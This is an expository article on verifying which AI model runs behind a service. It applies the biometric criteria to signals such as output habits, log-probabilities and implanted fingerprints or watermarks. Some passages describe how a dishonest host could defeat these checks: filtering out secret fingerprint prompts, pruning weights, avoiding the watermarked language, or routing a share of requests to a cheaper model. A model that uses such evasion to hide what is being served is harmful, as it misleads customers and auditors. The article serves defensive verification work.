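# Choosing signals to verify which AI model is deployed: the seven criteria for biometric traits applied to model identity

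## The seven biometric criteria and the problem of checking a deployed model

Model identity verification is the task of finding out which AI model is answering requests to a service. Most users of large language models never have a copy of the model they use. Their software sends a request naming a model over the internet and receives text in return. The reply usually includes a model name too, but the company that runs the service fills in that field and could put the same name on the output of a different model. Users can't reliably detect such a substitution just by reading the text.

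A model's weights are the learned numbers that, with the architecture (the layout of the computation), determine how the model computes its outputs. A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights, such as a dated release of a model. The provider is whoever runs the model and answers requests, who may not be its developer. An endpoint is one service address through which a provider offers a named model. The question is whether the checkpoint behind an endpoint is the one customers expect from its name. A mismatch can be innocent, as when a provider updates a model but keeps the old name, or a fault sends requests to the wrong machine. A provider may also deliberately substitute a small model because it costs less to run than the large one the customer is paying for.

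Several kinds of people have reason to check which model a service is running. A customer who buys access through a reseller wants to be sure of getting the model they paid for. A developer who has released weights under a licence wants to know whether another service is running them in breach of its terms. An auditor who has tested a model for safety needs to know that the public is using that same model. A regulator who has restricted a model wants to know that it has not returned under a new name.

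What could any of them measure? A signal is any measurable property that someone uses to check a model's identity, and the candidates are a mixed lot:

- Output patterns are regularities in the text itself, such as the answer a model favours when a question has many good ones.
- Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and they offer finer detail than text where a provider exposes them.
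- Properties of the weights are statistics that anyone who holds the file can compute directly from the learned numbers.
- Implanted fingerprints are identifying responses or patterns that somebody deliberately trained into a model, for example an odd reply to a secret prompt.
- Cryptographic or hardware evidence includes mathematical proofs that a particular computation took place, and attestation, a signed statement from trusted hardware about the software or weights it is running.

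An output pattern, a set of log-probabilities or a property of the weights is a natural fingerprint if it identifies a model and nobody deliberately added it.

Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour, is a reasonable place to look for help in choosing among these signals, because it also deals with unreliable labels. Clarke (1994), surveying how organisations identify people, found names risky to rely on because the common law lets anyone take any surname, and some people keep several. Passwords and cards only partly solve this problem. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) points out that a system can be confident that somebody has presented the right password or card, but not that the right person has. A fingertip is harder to hand to someone else than a password or card. By analogy, the model name in a reply is like the card,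 and a signal from the weights or the model's behaviour is more like the fingertip.

### The criteria

Jain, Ross and Prabhakar (2004), in *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition*, asked which human characteristics can serve as a biometric, and answered with seven considerations:

1. Universality: each person should have the characteristic.
2. Distinctiveness: any two people should differ sufficiently in it.
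3. Permanence: it should stay sufficiently constant over a period of time, judged by the matching criterion in use.
4. Collectability: it should be possible to measure it quantitatively.
5. Performance: the accuracy and speed that a system can achieve, the resources this takes, and the working conditions that affect it.
6. Acceptability: how willing people are to accept the use of the characteristic in their daily lives.
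7. Circumvention: how easily someone can fool the system by fraud.

Universality, distinctiveness, permanence and collectability are requirements on the trait itself, so one can consider them before building a system. Performance, acceptability and circumvention are properties of a working system and depend on its sensor, software and users. The same iris can do well in one installation and badly in another. A high value counts against the trait for circumvention, unlike for the other six criteria.

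The list is older than the 2004 paper. *An Identity-Authentication System Using Fingerprints* (Jain, Hong and colleagues, 1997) lists the same seven criteria and cites still earlier work for them. The usual citation is a 1999 book, *Biometrics: Personal Identification in Networked Society*, edited by Anil Jain, Ruud Bolle and Sharath Pankanti. Jain and Ross credit the criteria to that book in *Introduction to Biometrics*, a textbook chapter published after the 2004 paper.

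The names of the criteria also vary. The 2004 paper uses "distinctiveness" where the 1997 paper and the textbook chapter use "uniqueness", and the chapter uses "measurability" where the two papers use "collectability". Measurability is slightly stricter because it also requires that the measuring device not cause the person undue inconvenience and that the raw data be suitable for further processing.

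The change in the wording of the definitions matters more than the change of names. In 1997 uniqueness meant that no two persons should be the same in the characteristic, and permanence meant that it should not vary with time. *Biometric Identification* (Jain, Hong and Pankanti, 2000) was stricter, saying that the ideal trait should "neither change nor be alterable". By 2004 both definitions included the word "sufficiently", which made the criteria less strict but usable. Tests can show that a given matcher separates the people in a given population, over a given period, often enough for the purpose, whereas nobody can show that no two people on Earth share a trait. The relative version is surely the one to borrow for AI models, since the population of models grows every week and providers change their models on purpose.

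The seven criteria come from work on biometric traits, not software. Published work on recognising AI models borrows vocabulary and some error measures from biometrics, but no paper appears to have used all seven criteria to choose a signal. Applying them to AI models is an argument by analogy, which could hold for some criteria and fail for others.

### How the list was used

The biometric papers rate traits against the criteria in a table. Each row is a trait, each column is a criterion, and each cell is high, medium or low. *Fingerprint-Based Recognition* (Dass and Jain, 2006) includes a version adapted from a 2003 handbook. Three of its rows show how the table works.

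| Trait | Universality | Distinctiveness | Permanence | Collectability | Performance | Acceptability | Circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | medium | high | high | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Face | high | low | medium | high | low | high | high |
| Signature | low | low | low | high | low | high | high |

Fingerprints seem strongest on the criteria where faces are weakest. The ridges form before birth, and even identical twins have different ones. But universality is only medium, because a small fraction of people have fingers that a scanner cannot use. Manual workers, for instance, may have cuts and bruises that keep changing the print. Acceptability is also medium because, as Jain and colleagues wrote in 2000, people associate fingerprinting with the police.

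Nearly everyone has a face that a camera can capture, and few people object. The trouble was telling faces apart. In 2004 Jain and colleagues doubted that a face alone, without any context, could pick one person out of a large number with very high confidence, and they noted that the systems of the day struggled with changes of angle and lighting. (Face recognition has improved enormously since, so that row is a record of its time.)

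Signatures get the lowest rating for universality, distinctiveness and permanence. Some people's signatures vary substantially from one signing to the next, and a professional forger may be able to imitate them. Governments, courts and banks have accepted signatures anyway, so a trait can evidently be accepted because it is familiar and easy to collect, at least where the parties can tolerate the errors.

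The caption in the 2004 paper describes the table's ratings as the authors' perception, and the 2000 version rests on the perceptions of three biometrics experts. Nobody computed the ratings from data or proposed adding them up. The circumvention column shows how loose the method can be. Dass and Jain rate face and signature high and iris low, which fits the definition, since a high rating means that the system is easy to fool. The 2000 table reverses all three ratings even though it defines circumvention in almost the same words, apparently because its authors were rating resistance to fraud.

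Jain and colleagues concluded that no trait is optimal, because the right choice depends on the application. In their example, a bank that deals with its customers by telephone may prefer voice, even though fingerprints and irises are more accurate, because voice works with the equipment everyone already has. Jain (2005), in *Biometric Recognition*, recommended combining traits where one is too weak, because several together cover more of the population and an impostor has to fake them all at once.

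### From a measurement to a decision

Biometrics offers more than expert opinion as a basis for rating performance high or low. Jain and colleagues divide a biometric system into four parts. A sensor captures raw data, such as an image of a finger. A feature extractor reduces the data to features that help tell people apart, such as the points where ridges end or fork. A matcher compares these features with stored ones and produces a number. A database holds the stored features.

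In biometric enrolment, someone measures a trait of a known person and stores the result in a database as the reference, also called a template. Enrolling a model would mean measuring a signal from a trusted copy and storing the result. The sensor might be a fixed set of prompts and a program that records the replies.

Every later check depends on correct enrolment. The National Research Council committee warned that a stored reference does not guarantee that the name and other details attached to it are correct. If an auditor enrols the wrong checkpoint under the right name, every later check will treat that checkpoint as the correct one.

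Two measurements of the same finger are almost never identical, because the skin may be dry, the finger may land at a different angle, and the sensor adds noise. The matcher therefore returns a matching score *S* for how similar the new measurement is to the reference, and the operator picks a threshold *t*. The system accepts the claimed identity when *S* ≥ *t* and rejects it otherwise. The committee wrote that biometric recognition "measures similarity, not identity" and that a match is a judgement of probability.

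Two errors are possible. A false match is the acceptance of a wrong claim, and a false nonmatch is the rejection of a true one. The rates follow from the threshold:

- false match rate = the probability that *S* ≥ *t* when the two measurements come from different sources;
- false nonmatch rate = the probability that *S* < *t* when they come from the same source.

Some papers call these the false accept rate and the false reject rate. For a given system, raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false nonmatch rate.

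In an invented example, an auditor holds a trusted copy of a model called A and writes 100 questions that each have many acceptable answers, such as "Name a river." To enrol A, the auditor asks the trusted copy each question many times and stores the most common answer as the reference. To check an endpoint, the auditor asks it each question once and counts the answers that match the reference, for a score from 0 to 100. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even the real A will seldom score 100.

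Before using the test, the auditor tries it on known models. Ten fresh rounds with the trusted copy score 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 89, 86 and 82. One round with each of ten other models scores 88, 84, 79, 71, 66, 60, 52, 47, 41 and 35.

| Threshold | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 85 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 90 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 85, the false match and false nonmatch rates are both 10%. This shared value, the equal error rate, is useful for comparing two tests with a single number, but the threshold that produces it is seldom the right one to use. Jain and colleagues explain that police searching for a criminal accept many false matches, which they can examine by hand, so as not to miss the right person, while a high-security door must accept more false nonmatches to keep impostors out. A customer screening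 a dozen resellers for a closer look and a regulator about to accuse one of fraud would presumably need different thresholds for the same reason.

Error rates differ from person to person. Jain and Ross report a classification from speaker recognition that sorts users into types named after animals. Sheep are easy to recognise. Goats vary so much between measurements that the system keeps rejecting them. Lambs resemble many other people, so false matches are likely. Wolves are good at imitating others. In the invented example, the model that scored 88 might be a close relative of A, and an average over ten assorted models would not show how badly the test would do against a whole family of close relatives.

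Error rates also depend on the test as much as on the trait. Dass and Jain report that the best algorithm in a public fingerprint competition had an equal error rate of 0.1% in 2002, but the best in 2004 had a rate of 2% because the organisers used a harder set of prints. The 1997 paper reports that one manufacturer gave its system a false nonmatch rate of 0.3%, while Sandia National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, measured 25% in an independent test of the same system.

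A biometric system's measured accuracy also goes up if the operator turns away people whose samples are too poor to enrol, because the database then holds only good references. Jain and colleagues therefore want the failure-to-enrol rate reported next to the two error rates. A study of model fingerprints that dropped the models with noisy signals would deserve suspicion for the same reason.

### Checking a claim and searching for a name

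So far, we have tested one claim against one reference. This is verification, a one-to-one check of whether the deployed model is model A. Identification is a one-to-many search to find which of the known models it is, if any.

Identification is much harder because each additional reference adds another chance of a false match. If a system compares a measurement with *N* references, each comparison has the same false match rate, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)<sup>*N*</sup>. This is close to *N* times the false match rate as long as that product is small. Jain and colleagues describe a fingerprint system with a false match rate of one in 100,000. With 10,000 enrolled users, an impostor's finger has about a 10% chance of matching somebody, and an impostor who tries all ten fingers has a good chance of getting in.

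The auditor's test from the example would collapse much sooner. With a false match rate of 10% and references for 50 models, a model that is not on the list would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time. (Independence is also doubtful for models, since a model that resembles one member of a family is likely to resemble the others.)

Biometrics also distinguishes positive from negative recognition, and this distinction is relevant to the developer and the regulator. In positive recognition, a person claims an identity and wants the system to accept it. In negative recognition, the system tries to establish that someone is a person they deny being, such as a traveller on a watch list. Passwords and cards are useless for negative recognition because the traveller has no reason to produce the right one. Similarly, a provider that secretly runs a restricted model will not name it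 truthfully, so the signal must identify the model without the provider's help.

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing whether each pair of measurements in the trial came from the same source. This is easy with fingerprints, because each finger is a separate source. DNA causes some trouble because identical twins share it. Anyone with the file can copy a model's weights exactly, or change them slightly and keep the name, so a tester has to decide what counts as the same model before counting false matches.

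## What counts as the same model: copies, versions, endpoints and families

Biometrics researchers rarely have to define what counts as the same person, because they assume that each person has one body, that nobody can duplicate or exchange it at will, and that it is present when the sensor measures it. Biometric papers seldom state these assumptions, but Jain and colleagues come close when they compare biometric traits with passwords and keys. They say that a trait is much harder to copy or share, and that online recognition requires the person to be present. They acknowledge exceptions, since a patient attacker with a legitimate user's help can make an artificial finger that fools a scanner. But that finger is a forgery, and a better scanner might detect it.

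None of these assumptions holds for models. Unrelated companies can run the same model on many machines at once. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested 165 models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other hosts, and counted 53 hosting companies behind them. Weights are a file, so a copy is identical to the original and equally genuine. A provider can load a different checkpoint between two requests without changing the endpoint's address or name.

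The assumption of presence also fails, because a tester who sends a request doesn't know which machine answers it. A reseller could forward the request to the developer's own service and pass back the reply. A perfect match would then show that the reseller has access to the model, but not that it runs the model itself.

### Why weights are more like a key

If a host answers exactly as model A would, the host has A's weights or can query someone who does. The answers don't show who is running the weights, just as a correct password doesn't show who typed it.

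Comparing weights to a password or key has limits. People can change a leaked password, but a developer can't recall a checkpoint that strangers have downloaded, so in this respect weights are more like a fingertip. Also, a key matters only for the access it gives, while the verifier often wants to recognise the weights themselves. Fingerprinting a model therefore makes sense for checking which weights are running, but it can't establish who is running them.

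This follows from the definitions of the two error rates. Suppose that host 1 and host 2 run the same file with the same software and settings, and that an auditor has enrolled host 1. Any signal comes either from the weights directly or from outputs, which depend on the weights, the settings, the prompt and chance. Everything but chance is equal, so the matching score *S* has the same probability distribution at both hosts. If the auditor wants to accept host 1 and reject host 2, then for every threshold *t*:

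false match rate = P(*S* ≥ *t* at host 2) = P(*S* ≥ *t* at host 1) = 1 − false nonmatch rate

When two hosts run identical copies of a model, a threshold that accepts host 1 in 99% of trials also accepts host 2 in 99% of trials. The equal error rate is 50%, the same as guessing at random. Asking more questions or having full access to both weight files doesn't help. An implanted fingerprint doesn't help either, because copying the weights also copies the fingerprint.

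Identical twins are also hard to tell apart with DNA tests, but an examiner can use their fingerprints instead, because those develop separately. Two copies of a model file don't develop separately, so any measurement gives the same result for both until somebody trains or edits one of them.

Evidence that distinguishes identical copies has to come from outside the weights, such as a contract, billing records, server logs, the certificate that ties a web address to a company, an inspection of the data centre, or attestation from the hardware. A developer could also give each licensee a slightly different copy. A signal could then show whose copy leaked, but not who is running it now.

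Hosts that offer nominally the same weights often give different measurements. Bruckner repeatedly asked each model for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compared the distributions of the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

| Answers compared | Median distance |
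|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two hosting companies | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The gap between 0.140 and 0.227 is evidence about how a host runs a model, and only indirectly about which host it is. The gap presumably comes from differences in software, numerical precision and hidden instructions, or from a host that isn't running the advertised weights at all. A second host could close it by adopting the first one's setup, so the gap isn't a reliable way to tell hosts apart.

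### Five claims that a check might settle

Bruckner distinguishes a checkpoint from the endpoints that serve it and from the family of related checkpoints to which it belongs. Cisco, the networking company, makes a further distinction in a 2026 study with VAIL, a firm that fingerprints models by their behaviour. Cisco treats a model's lineage as one question and asks separately who hosts it, who receives the prompts and who controls the updates. Evidence about one can't substitute for evidence about the other. There seems to be no standard list of identity claims for models, but these distinctions, extended a little, give five:

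1. Same weights: the endpoint runs exactly this checkpoint, number for number.
2. Same lineage: the weights behind the endpoint descend from this checkpoint.
3. Same behaviour: the endpoint answers as the reference copy would, within a stated tolerance, on the inputs that matter.
4. Same serving configuration: the provider runs the model at the same numerical precision, with the same sampling settings, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text).
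5. Same operator: a particular company runs the machines and receives the prompts.

The same weights in the same configuration produce the same behaviour, apart from random variation. Few other inferences from one claim to another are safe. Cisco notes that two models may resemble each other because they share training data or a teacher model, so similar behaviour doesn't prove lineage. It therefore formally claims provenance only when it has evidence that one set of weights derives from the other. Models that share a lineage can also behave differently. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model descended from Meta's Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Alibaba's Qwen models than to those of any Llama checkpoint. None of the first four claims establishes who the operator is.

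Different people need to verify different claims. A developer enforcing a licence that covers modified versions needs to verify lineage, as does a regulator worried that a restricted model will be redeployed after slight retraining. A safety auditor wants the public to get the behaviour the auditor tested, which usually means the same weights in the same configuration. A hospital sending patient records to a service may care most about who operates it. A reseller's customer would probably accept the same behaviour, unless the contract specifies a particular checkpoint.

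### Hard cases

The table shows how some common changes make a model differ from the original checkpoint in its original configuration. It omits the operator because the original provider or someone else could make most of these changes.

| Change | Same weights? | Same lineage? | Same behaviour? | Same configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | no | yes | usually close | no |
| Fine-tuned model | no | yes | partly | possibly |
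| Small adapter added to shared weights | only the shared part | yes | partly | debatable |
| Merge of two models | no | yes, with two parents | partly | possibly |
| Router that chooses among models | for some requests | for some requests | for some requests | no |
| Changed system prompt | yes | yes | often not | no |
| Name repointed to a new checkpoint | no | often | partly | possibly |

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, so 0.7312 might become 0.73. The rounded copy fails an exact comparison with the original, though its answers may hardly change. A customer who paid for full precision has grounds to complain about the rounding, but a developer looking for unlicensed copies would want a check that ignores it.

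Changing the system prompt leaves a model's weights the same but can change its answers considerably. The auditor described earlier enrolled a model with questions such as "Name a river." If the provider then tells the same model to act as a travel agent for Egypt, it will answer "the Nile" much more often. If this lowers the score below the threshold, the test rejects the endpoint. That rejection is a false nonmatch if the claim was about weights, but a correct detection if the claim was about configuration.

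An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. The common low-rank form replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A host can keep one copy of *W* in memory and switch adapters between customers, so that the adapter looks like part of the configuration. It can also add *BA* to *W* once and save the result as an ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint. Both methods give the same answers apart from rounding, but whether the weights count as "the same" as the original model's depends on which one the host uses.

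Merging poses a different problem because the resulting model descends from more than one parent. The simplest merge averages the weights of two models with the same architecture, *W* = *αW*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *α*)*W*<sub>B</sub>. An identification system that must return one name can identify only one of the parents, and a system with a high threshold for a match may return neither.

A router sends each request to one of several models, perhaps easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. If it randomly sends a share *q<sub>i</sub>* of the test questions to model *i*, the tester sees a blend in which each answer has probability Σ *q<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>*(answer). That blend can be stable enough to enrol, but it doesn't belong to any one checkpoint, so Bruckner left routers out of the study.

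Routing can also hide a partial substitution. In the earlier invented example, the trusted copy averaged 91.5 matching answers out of 100, and the least similar of the other models scored 35. A provider that secretly sent one question in ten to that model would still average about 86, above the threshold of 85. A claim that an endpoint runs model A therefore needs to include the share of requests that model A answers.

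### What vendors' version names promise

OpenAI gives developers two kinds of model name. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one snapshot. An alias such as gpt-4o refers to whichever snapshot OpenAI currently assigns to it. An auditor can enrol a snapshot once, but may need a new reference each time OpenAI points the alias to a different snapshot.

The model behind an alias can change often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, chat-latest points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI says it will keep updating the alias regularly and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. A model can also change under a name that doesn't include "latest". On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, the interface for developers' software, and kept the name.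 OpenAI describes another name, Daybreak Red, as an alias for "advanced cybersecurity models", which suggests that it covers more than one model.

The company announces all of this, so it isn't deceptive. An older edition of OpenAI's API reference lists changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible. A developer who moves from one dated GPT-4o snapshot to the next should expect the same messages to work differently. So two snapshots can share a family name and an operator even though OpenAI expects them to behave differently.

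Model names confuse some customers. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to know when gpt-4o had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot. The answer listed aliases and their current snapshots, but not the dates of the changes. In *Clarification needed*, another thread on the forum, a customer asked whether the retirement of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 applied only to that snapshot or to gpt-5-mini as a whole. The customer was sending many requests, and the suggested replacement cost more.

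Bruckner found that catalogues routinely list the same weights under several names, such as a moving alias, a dated snapshot, a free version and a faster version. A tester who treated each name as a separate model would count correct matches between them as false matches. Bruckner removed the duplicates before calculating anything.

Even a dated name identifies only the release. The customer still has to take the vendor's word for the numerical precision and the hidden instructions, and another host can offer the same release with different ones.

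### The legal test for a modified model

Lawmakers have also had to decide when a modified model counts as a different one, because somebody must be responsible for a model after another company has changed it. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Running a model does not by itself make a company its provider.

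The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on these duties, acknowledges that distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore defines a model broadly, starting from the large training run that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

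A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats the difference as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other models. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification.

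The Commission had considered treating the original provider more like everyone else. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that under the preliminary guidelines, a provider's own modification would have produced a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The final version dropped this threshold, and later work by the original provider now never creates a new model, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

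So a company could retrain its model until the weights and behaviour were unrecognisable and, for the purposes of these duties, still have the same model. If an outside firm did the same work on the same checkpoint, the result could have a new provider, even if the two files were identical. No signal from the weights can settle a question that depends on who did the training, and a fingerprint can't measure how much computation the training used. A fingerprint could still help a regulator show that a supposedly new model descends from an old one, which is the first step in applying the one-third rule.

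Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) criticise the rule in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, arguing that some modifications need little computation yet substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. They describe an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under its own brand, with its own prompts and a search over each client's documents. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model because it had barely modified GPT-4. Its chatbots might well still fail a behavioural comparison with plain GPT-4.

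The European Commission calls the one-third threshold indicative, and its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A separate test applies to AI systems, the finished products that contain models. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider.

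### A renamed model: Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the launch announcement left out where the model came from. Within hours a developer inspected the tool's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor confirmed the connection to Kimi, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement.

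Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued training Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on a large body of data that was mostly code. Cursor then updated all the parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. It also trained some additional layers from scratch to make the model faster.

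Composer 2 therefore has different weights from Kimi K2.5, but it is certainly derived from that model. Its behaviour differs at least in part, since The Decoder reports that the extra training changed the benchmark results. A check for exact weights would correctly report no match, but that result would mislead a customer who wanted to know whether the product had Chinese origins.

VentureBeat quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of the total computation for Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If that is right, the modification used about three times as much computation as the original, or nine times the European Commission's threshold. Cursor would then be the provider of the modified model in the EU under the Commission's rule of thumb, even though every version of Composer 2 derives from Moonshot's file.

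A label that Cursor had neglected to change, rather than a fingerprint, revealed the connection. Labels are usually poor evidence, but this one is more believable than most because it contradicted the impression Cursor had given. Cursor soon blocked that way of reading the traffic, so the next investigator might have to rely on the model's behaviour.

Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, offers a model called Palmyra X5 as its own. In Bruckner's study, the distance between its answers and those of an open Qwen model was 0.141, practically the same as the median of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. This is strong evidence that the two models behave similarly on these questions. It would fit either unmodified Qwen weights or a Qwen model that Writer had trained further without changing the numbers and colours it tends to choose. Bruckner makes no accusation and allows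 for innocent explanations of such anomalies, such as updated weights. Behaviour alone can't settle the lineage, so somebody would have to examine the weights or get an account of the training from Writer.

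## Universality, measurability and acceptability: which signals exist, can be collected and will be permitted

An outsider can't examine Palmyra X5's weights unless Writer permits it. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, although it named GLM-5.2 as the base of the successor, Palmyra x6. A file that no customer will see may clearly identify X5's base model. Universality, measurability and acceptability belong together because each depends on who has access to what.

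As with biometric traits, a signal is universal if every model that someone might need to check has it. Which models those are depends on the task. A regulator that wants to identify whatever model is behind an endpoint needs a signal that all models have, while a developer that only wants to recognise its own model can use a mark that no other model carries.

### Habits that every model has

Natural fingerprints come closest to being universal, because a model that has to pick something will have some preference, whether or not its developer cares what it is. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked four models which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, and all four chose the lion 20 times out of 20. When asked simply to choose one African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the giraffe every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose the elephant, Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly chose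 the zebra, and Kimi K2.6 stayed with the lion. Presumably nobody trained these models to prefer different animals.

Parikh used 96 questions of this kind, such as "Name a poet", and recorded how often each of 94 models gave each one-word answer. With 40 further answers, the right model could be identified 92.5% of the time. Providers did not have to help with the test or even know about it. Coverage was wide but incomplete, since 12 of the 106 models that Parikh sampled did not have enough usable answers in time. Models that produce only images cannot answer such questions at all, so a signal that is nearly universal among chat models can be useless for other kinds of model.

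### Marks that somebody has to add

Implanted fingerprints exist only in models that somebody has prepared. The method in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) is old by the standards of the field, but it shows the idea plainly:

1. The developer invents a secret prompt that nobody would type by accident. It is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT".
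2. The developer chooses a reply that has nothing to do with the prompt, in this case the Japanese word for hedgehog.
3. The developer trains the model to give that reply to ten such prompts, and mixes in ordinary instructions so that the model doesn't start talking nonsense. Sixty examples suffice, and a model with 13 billion parameters needs less than a minute on one processor.
4. The developer publishes the weights and keeps the prompts secret.
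5. Later, the developer sends the prompts to a suspicious service. If it replies "hedgehog", it is probably running the published model or a descendant.

The researchers marked 11 models this way and then fine-tuned them on other data, as an unlicensed user might. One variant still gave the right reply every time, but reading that reply requires part of the suspect model's weights, which a service that only answers requests does not provide. The simplest variant that works through requests alone kept 32% to 78% of its replies, depending on the model, and lowered scores on ordinary tests. With a more natural wording of the secret prompt, all the replies survived in 11 of 12 trials on four models, and three quarters survived in the other trial.

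The method did worse in later tests. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, tried it on three newer models. It failed on all three after they set half the weights to zero, a way of making a model cheaper to run. On two of the three, it mostly failed when the system prompt mentioned which company was deploying the model. GPT-5 mini also recognised the secret prompts when Gloaguen and colleagues asked it to look for fingerprinting attempts, so a dishonest host could presumably filter them out.

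Gloaguen and colleagues' own method hides a faint statistical pattern in everything the model writes on one broad subject or in one language, in their case French. It builds on an existing kind of text watermark, which uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Normally the software that picks the words applies this watermark, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Gloaguen and colleagues instead trained the model itself to favour green tokens when writing French. For other text, they penalised any token that became more probable than in the original model.

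To look for the mark, the developer asks a service many questions in French and counts the green tokens. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green at each step, and a share *g* of the *n* tokens in the answers turns out to be green, the test score (leaving out a correction factor) is:

*Z* = (*g* − *γ*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)/*n*)

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that a marked model uses 52% green tokens. A single answer of 200 tokens gives a z-score of about 0.6, which is too low to be evidence of the mark. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each give a z-score of about 12.6, which would almost never occur by chance. If a host weakens the mark by retraining the model, the developer may therefore still detect it by asking more questions. Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 questions and put the cost at about 20 US cents.

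The tests used marked versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with five detection runs in each setting. Detection succeeded every time, including after fine-tuning, quantisation, the removal of half the weights, new system prompts, and translation of the answers into Chinese and back. Further training on French conversations did not erase the mark either. The detector never flagged the unmarked originals.

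Ordinary performance barely changed. The average score on eight tests stayed at 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.58 for the Qwen model, and fell from 0.63 to 0.62 for the largest. French scores fell by one to three points. The largest loss was in the smallest model's coding score, which fell from 0.37 to 0.31. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of small models to any retraining. All three models are far smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive for the models that people are most likely to pay for. The method also relies on keeping the language secret, because a host that learned it was French could refuse to answer in French, although it would lose its French-speaking customers.

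Someone who buys access from an untrusted seller can't implant a mark, because that means changing the weights and a customer can only send requests. Putting a secret rule in the prompt, such as "if I mention the moon, answer hedgehog", wouldn't identify the model, because almost any model would follow it. Customers also can't demand a mark from the developer after the fact. Yan and colleagues rule out watermarks for their own purpose because an outside party doesn't control how developers train and release models.

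These customers have good reason to want a check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers 24 endpoints from shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, and another three gave answers suspiciously far from the official model's. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini behaved more like Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. A buyer in this market needs a natural fingerprint because the seller has no reason to cooperate.

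Implanted marks suit a developer who plans ahead, and a law requiring them could make them common among developers who obey it. However, marking a model does not mark copies that are already in circulation. Marking also changes the weights, so the marked model is, strictly speaking, a new checkpoint.

### What each level of access makes measurable

For a model, measurability seems to depend on whether the person checking can collect the signal with the access they have. An auditor inside the company may be able to collect a signal that a customer cannot.

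| Access | What someone can measure | Who has it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply details and self-description | Stated name, number of tokens billed, response time | Any customer |
| Text | Favourite answers, replies to secret prompts | Any customer |
| Some log-probabilities | Chances of the likeliest tokens at each step | Customers of some models |
| All log-probabilities | Chances of every possible token | Whoever runs the model |
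| Internal activations | Intermediate numbers that the model computes while answering | Whoever runs the model |
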